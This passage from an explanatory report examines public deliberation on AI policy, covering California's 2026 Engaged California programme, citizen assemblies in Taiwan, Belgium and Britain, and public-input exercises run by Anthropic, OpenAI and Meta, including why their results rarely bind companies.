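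Advocates might also win policies they didn't particularly want. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing. That frustration could support a law on frontier models, or it could lead to a ban on large data centers and a discount on electricity. A campaign has to explain honestly how its proposal relates to that frustration, because voters who joined over power bills may leave once the bills fall.

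### California's open invitation

A deliberative exercise gives people time to discuss a question with others before they answer. The largest recent one on AI in the United States began in May 2026, when Governor Newsom opened Engaged California, a state programme for online public discussion, to every resident. The programme had previously consulted survivors of the Los Angeles fires and state employees.

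Engaged California asked people about AI's effect on work and the economy. From May 7 to July 2, they could fill in a questionnaire about their own experience and say what they thought the government should do (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The state then invited some of them to small online discussions with a facilitator. The California Governor's Office promised that these groups would reflect the state's workforce (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Staff used a language model to look for themes in the comments and sort them for the final report, according to Government Technology.

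Engaged California's *What we heard* records more than 2,700 participants, about one in 14,000 residents. The fact that they chose to take part matters more than their number. The state filled the discussion groups by lottery, but it drew only from questionnaire participants who had volunteered, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*.

A lottery among volunteers can't remove the bias in who volunteered. Suppose 30% of Californians want strict rules on AI and are twice as likely as everyone else to sign up. Their share of the volunteers would be:

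(0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 46%

A random draw from those volunteers would also contain about 46%. Balancing the groups by age, sex and occupation would help only if those traits explained who wanted strict rules. The state could have drawn names from the whole population first, as Taiwan did.

The results came out on October 13. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The third theme concerns uses, and the first could apply to uses or development. Some participants did raise development. One suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted to force companies to "open up their black box". But the state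 had asked about jobs, so the results don't show whether participants wanted companies to slow down.

The published themes also don't show whether people changed their minds. Jeffery Marino, the programme's director, and a co-designer argued in the Miami Herald that a standard survey reduces differences to an average, whereas deliberation tests them against real trade-offs, such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining. Surveys can report differences between groups, though. Their main weakness is that people answer alone and quickly. To show that discussion helps, the state would need to publish what participants thought before and after it.

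An executive order from May told Californian departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves each department to judge what is practicable. Newsom's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53, but he had signed SB 53 before the exercise began, so participants did not influence it. The programme is therefore advisory, at level 1 of the Democracy Levels.

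AB 2103, a bill about the programme, would require the state to report each year on the follow-up to earlier deliberations, according to a California Legislature analysis. It would also bar outside funders from helping to choose topics or taking part in the discussions. The reports wouldn't bind the governor, but residents could use them to check which recommendations the state had ignored.

### Assemblies in Taiwan, Belgium and Britain

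Taiwan has the clearest case of an assembly that influenced a law on AI. In 2024, the government selected 447 people, who met online in small groups to discuss fake advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. They favoured making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement and share liability for losses if they did not. Within months, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposes similar duties on platforms.

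Taiwan's assembly on scams was easier than a vote on frontier AI would be, because it considered a single use of AI that almost everybody disliked, the government wanted an answer, and ministers could turn that answer into a bill at once. Legislators might have acted against the scams without an assembly, though its support helped them resist complaints from the platforms. Companies that build frontier models would have much more to lose than the platforms if an assembly wanted slower development, and most of them are outside Taiwan's reach.

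In early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium asked 60 residents, chosen by lot, the broader question of what role AI should have in Europe. They heard from experts and discussed the question over three weekends. They saw benefits in areas like health care but wanted people to stay in control of important decisions. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could comment on how to apply the law but couldn't affect the choice between regulating uses and regulating models.

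Britain's People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 people chosen by lot. Connected by Data set it up to follow public events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel asked for a global body, including citizens, to govern AI, and for a British system with citizens at its centre. Its subject was closer to AI's development, since the summit dealt with frontier models. But 11 people can't represent a country statistically, and the government had not commissioned the panel or promised to act on its advice.

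None of these exercises asked members whether companies should build superintelligence or how long they should wait between models. An advocate who expects an assembly to choose a slowdown therefore has to rely on polls of people who haven't deliberated. Landemore and Tang hope a global assembly might make that choice.

### What companies did with the answers

AI companies have run some of the largest exercises. The three best known all began in 2023 and mostly concerned how a chatbot should behave.

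| Exercise | Participants and selection | Subject | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region | Principles for a chatbot's answers | Trained a research model and used one clause in a released one |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI | Ten teams, each with $100,000 and its own method of recruiting | Mostly rules for chatbots, and ways of making them | Set up a team to develop ways of gathering public input |
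| Meta, Community Forum on generative AI | 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for chatbots | Treated the results as advice |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most things, although the software identified two groups with different opinions. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in the version Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and on making the chatbot accessible, for example to people with disabilities.

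The model trained on the public's principles did about as well as the comparison model on language and mathematics tests, and showed less bias in nine social categories. Participants voted on statements without discussing them face to face, so the results don't show how deliberation would have changed their views. The exercise also started from the premise that Anthropic would build the model.

One of OpenAI's ten teams, which included Aviv Ovadya of the Democracy Levels, did measure support for a finished policy. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya et al., 2023) describes how Americans wrote guidelines for chatbots that answer questions about medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants discussed a topic online, a language model turned their points of agreement into draft clauses, and experts and members of the public revised the draft. Between 75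 and 81% of participants supported the final guidelines, as did at least 70% of every group the team examined, including both political parties. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000.

Those figures weaken the excuse that consulting the public is always too slow or expensive. Two weeks is shorter than most frontier training runs. But OpenAI had said from the beginning that the grants were experiments and the results would not bind it. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules in response, but it kept the right to reject their suggestions and rejected some.

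Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys people before and after they discuss balanced briefing material in small groups. Overall, participants became slightly more positive about AI's effects. Majorities were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations and behave in a humanlike way, as long as users knew about it. This is some evidence against the idea that deliberation makes the public more cautious, though discussing the risk of losing control of AI might do so.

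The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied why exercises like these so rarely bind the company. For *Going public* (2023), Lara Groves and three colleagues interviewed 12 people, some who work in commercial AI laboratories and others who study public participation. Most supported involving the public and thought it would make AI more beneficial, so the obstacle wasn't simple hostility to the idea.

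They described practical barriers inside the companies. Participation takes money and staff time, and it tends to depend on a few enthusiasts in different teams. Some worried about exploiting participants, who give their time and experience to a profitable company. Companies have little incentive to publish what they did. It's also hard to consult people about a general-purpose model, since nobody knows yet who will use it or for what. Groves and colleagues conclude that, because of these barriers, projects are occasional, give participants no power over decisions and have little lasting effect on the company.

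Twelve interviews are too few to measure how common each barrier is, and companies have run larger exercises since. But the explanation fits Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which each chose the question and decided afterwards what to use. Money and enthusiasm would remove some of the barriers, but they wouldn't give a company a reason to let outsiders delay its product while competitors released theirs. A binding public decision about the pace of development would therefore probably have to come from a law that applied to all of them.
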